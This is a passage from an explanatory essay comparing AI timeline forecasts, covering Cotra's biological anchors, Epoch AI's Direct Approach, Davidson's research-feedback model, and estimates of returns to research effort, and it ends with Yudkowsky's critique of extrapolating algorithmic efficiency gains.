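| 1.68× (16-month doubling) | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 3× (central estimate for language models) | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 60× (highest average for catch-up) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000× (WaveNet) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

With a target of a million, using WaveNet's rate instead of the image classification rate changes the date by about five years. Changing the target matters even more at the lower rates. At threefold a year, the date is between 2.6 and 10.2 years away, depending on the column. The calculation looks precise only because it treats the target as known, but nobody has observed how much compute human-level AI needs. Progress in a single method doesn't help estimate the target, because it measures only how fast the remaining gap is shrinking.

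The forecasts also assume that efficiency gains and growth in physical compute continue at the same rates. WaveNet's rate would have to continue for 19 months, though DeepMind reported it for only 12, and efficiency would have to rise about 70,000-fold in those 19 months. If growth in physical compute slowed to 1.5-fold a year, reaching the million-fold target would take 15 years instead of 6.5 at the 16-month rate, and 9 years instead of 5.1 at threefold a year. Efficiency would probably grow more slowly too, since some of the gains in language models depend on scale.

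### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, she first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then forecast when that much would be affordable, given trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Her guesses at the compute needed, the "biological anchors", are based for example on the computing capacity of the human brain or on all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history.

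Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes her reasoning. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure. She also cited their figure for integer programming, where solution time halved every 13 months over 21 years, and a colleague's interpretation of Grace's six domains, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. The integer programming figure was weak support, since Koch and colleagues later measured a doubling time of 3.5 years.

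She then lowered the rate, because these were narrow problems with clear benchmarks that large groups could work on directly. Nobody could optimize the training of a transformative model directly, since nobody had trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her final rate was about 1.3-fold a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the same blog, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

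*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with Epoch AI's later data, which John Crox compiled in a 2025 review of a related model. The physical growth in the middle column below follows from the other two figures.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
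| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Measured in logarithms, about three quarters of the error in effective compute came from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's adjustment for generality accounts for only a third of that part. Without the adjustment, she would have used a rate of 1.68-fold a year, still far below threefold. Most of the efficiency error therefore came from using image classification to represent frontier AI.

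The retrospective attributes Cotra's low rate to AlexNet's easy threshold, since efficiency improves faster on harder tasks, such as those at the frontier. This can't be the whole explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu found a much faster rate than Hernandez and Brown even near AlexNet's level. The threefold estimate is also very uncertain, so Cotra's rate was low but not far outside the range of later estimates.

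Cotra's model also understated uncertainty. In a critique that the retrospective cites, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the model treated algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value and should have used a distribution that changes over time. According to the retrospective, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.

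### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model from 2023, uses a distribution for the efficiency rate. The baseline comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers and is a 2.5-fold gain a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), or a doubling every nine months, with an 80% interval from 1.8-fold to 6-fold. Epoch AI then multiplies the rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", which represents how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be than progress in computer vision.

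The values for this multiplier come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. In the appendix, the distribution has a median of 0.66, which lowers the rate to about 1.8-fold a year, and an 80% interval of 0.35 to 1.2. Like Cotra, the staff leaned toward computer vision being the faster field, but they allowed for the possibility that it was the slower one. They also set a limit on total progress after 2023, with a median of about 160,000-fold.

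The appendix gives the baseline an average of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.5-fold, but the main text gives 0.4. The higher figure matches an earlier staff poll that the computer vision estimate was supposed to replace, so Epoch AI may not have updated the appendix. With the higher figure, the adjusted rate is 2.3-fold a year.

The target matters more. Epoch AI assumes that AI will be transformative once it can write text as long as a scientific paper that a human judge can't reliably distinguish from an expert's. A model with a lower loss imitates its training text more closely, so a judge has to read more before noticing a difference:

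tokens a judge needs ≈ slowdown × constant / (loss − lowest possible loss)

The slowdown is how much more text a person needs than an ideal statistical judge. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Its poll gave a median of 53, with the 15th percentile at 10 and the 85th at 290.

This 30-fold range shifts the forecast date by years. In the scaling law that Epoch AI uses, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so making it 30 times smaller takes 30^(1/0.15), or several billion, times as much compute. At the 15-fold yearly growth in the threefold row of the earlier table, that takes about eight years. Epoch AI later narrowed its range of targets because the method gives an upper bound, which would reduce the difference to about six years. One opinion poll about human readers therefore changes the forecast more than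 the choice between 1.8-fold and threefold efficiency gains does.

With its default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI warned that this output was not its overall view.

### Models in which AI speeds up research

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach extrapolate past efficiency gains without modeling who makes them. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI takes over part of the research and speeds up those gains. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats his growth assumptions as close to Cotra's, including a 1.3-fold yearly gain from algorithms, and reports that adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's model to Epoch AI's, the date moved to 2030, a slightly larger change than the feedback had made.

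*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the feedback works. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of them from AI that can do all of them. The share of tasks AI can do and the compute available for experiments and for running the AI together determine how much research gets done. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, uses a similar method. Both models set the final target much as Cotra did.

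The AI Futures team, which published that description along with its own model, also thinks of the target as a time horizon. According to the retrospective, the team guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously begin to improve itself. Unlike a brain-based target, which nobody can check, this one can already be used to test leading models. However, the horizon needed in practice may be quite different from the team's guess when measured on METR's chart.

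| Forecast | Efficiency rate and source | Adjustment for generality | Yearly gain used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* | 16 months, image classifiers | widened, mostly upwards | 1.6–2× |
| Cotra | 16 months, image classifiers; also integer programming and Grace's domains | slowed by judgment | about 1.3× |
| Direct Approach | 9 months, image classifiers | multiplied by 0.66 (median of a staff poll), with a limit | about 1.8× |
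| Davidson | close to Cotra's | rises as AI does more of the research | about 1.3× before AI contributes |

### Returns to research effort

A model with such feedback needs to know how much additional progress more research brings. Forecasters have estimated this from single fields too. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for productivity growth:

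growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, further improvements get harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much more progress comes from more research at a given time. The ratio r = λ / β gives the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of research input doubles efficiency twice in the long run.

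The ratio r becomes critical once AI does the research. With fixed hardware, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β (r > 1), each improvement speeds up the next. If r is less than 1, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the research input. They converted 255 measurements of playing strength into efficiency by counting every 99 Elo points as a doubling. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests per day by 23%. Dividing the two rates gives an r of 2.4, but this works only if both have grown exponentially for long enough to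 settle into a steady relationship, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted a small neural network to judge positions. A statistical model that allows for jumps gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Applied to the same data, one method implies that self-improving research would accelerate and the other that it would slow down. Even the better estimate is not significantly below 1. Stockfish's developers may also have run more tests when they saw promising ideas, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing on progress is really the effect of promising ideas on testing.

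For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of the researchers who had published on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimated r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

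A field can improve quickly without having high returns. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but their estimated r is more than twice as high, because the number of computer vision researchers grew nearly eight times as fast. One therefore can't infer much about returns from WaveNet's speedup without knowing how much more effort DeepMind put into it.

The figure for SAT solvers is also doubtful. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law with Fichte and colleagues' finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. But that finding was about the number of problems solved, not speed. With Grace's doubling time of six and a half years and the same growth in researchers, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 1.3 instead of 4.2.

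Choosing the right input is also difficult. For chess, the input could be the few people who work on leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which makes the returns look lower. Counts of researchers also leave out the growth in compute for experiments.

### Would AI-run research accelerate itself?

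Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses these estimates to examine what would happen if AI automated all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In its model, which ignores the loss from researchers duplicating each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take about ten months. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 81 days. Forethought expects physical limits to end such an acceleration eventually, but doesn't know how far beyond the first automated researchers those limits lie.

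Of the five fields, Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision, with an estimate of 1.4, because it is the most relevant to leading AI systems. Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general, dividing Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates to get an r of 4. But that median is for problems of size one billion. The same division gives about 2 for size one million and 0.9 for size one thousand, so the choice of problem size alone can determine whether the estimate implies that research accelerates.

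Forethought then adjusts for what these figures leave out. Better fine-tuning and tools for a finished model might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by perhaps another factor of two, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 because compute was growing during past progress, which allowed more and larger experiments and let researchers find methods that work only at new scales.

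The reduction for fixed hardware matters because the scale-dependent gains in language models would largely stop if the largest training runs stopped growing. The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence that efficiency gains can continue without larger runs, since its contributors kept finding improvements on a fixed machine, although they borrowed many of the ideas from research with access to more compute.

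Long training runs could also delay each new generation of AI researchers. Forethought replies that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more capable system.

Forethought considers an acceleration at least fairly likely but is not confident. Its final range extends well to both sides of 1, and most of that width comes from judgments about how AI research differs from the fields that have data. The single-field estimates make acceleration plausible without showing that it would happen.

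### Cheaper routes to old results

All of these rates measure how much less compute it takes to repeat something researchers can already do. A second commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* distinguished this from finding new abilities more efficiently, guessed that past improvements were split about evenly between the two, and argued that only the second kind brings human-level AI closer. The author agreed that the estimates covered only more efficient ways of doing known things, and did not know how to begin estimating the rest.

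Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes a similar objection central to its criticism of Cotra's forecast. Yudkowsky argued that more efficient ways of reaching old results do not measure the distance to new ones. He expected a new paradigm that would not fit into a steady rate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. A halving time for the cost of steamships would not have predicted that change.

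*Biological Anchors* defends the modelers by arguing that Cotra's forecast already counts new methods as algorithmic progress. A computer with unlimited power could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so even a completely new method is a way to do with less computation something already possible in principle. This is true as a definition, but it doesn't supply a rate, and Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure includes no saving as large as the one from replacing exhaustive search.

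Cotra treated steady efficiency gains separately from the chance of a breakthrough that cuts the compute required from an impossible amount to a feasible one, and used Hernandez and Brown's data only for the steady gains. Epoch AI allows for new methods by treating the compute requirement in the Direct Approach as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. Epoch doubts that the bound is too high by more than a few orders of magnitude if current kinds of language models remain dominant.

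Events up to 2026 have favored the modelers over Yudkowsky on how AI would improve. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, progress kept coming mainly from more compute and measurable efficiency gains, without the paradigm shift he expected. Reasoning models visibly changed the pace around 2024, but the retrospective considers that change too small to count as a paradigm shift. Yudkowsky did better on timing. He had argued that AI would probably arrive before Cotra's median, because if deep learning took until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster in the meantime. Forecasts have since moved much closer to his expectation, though mainly because deep learning itself advanced faster than Cotra assumed.
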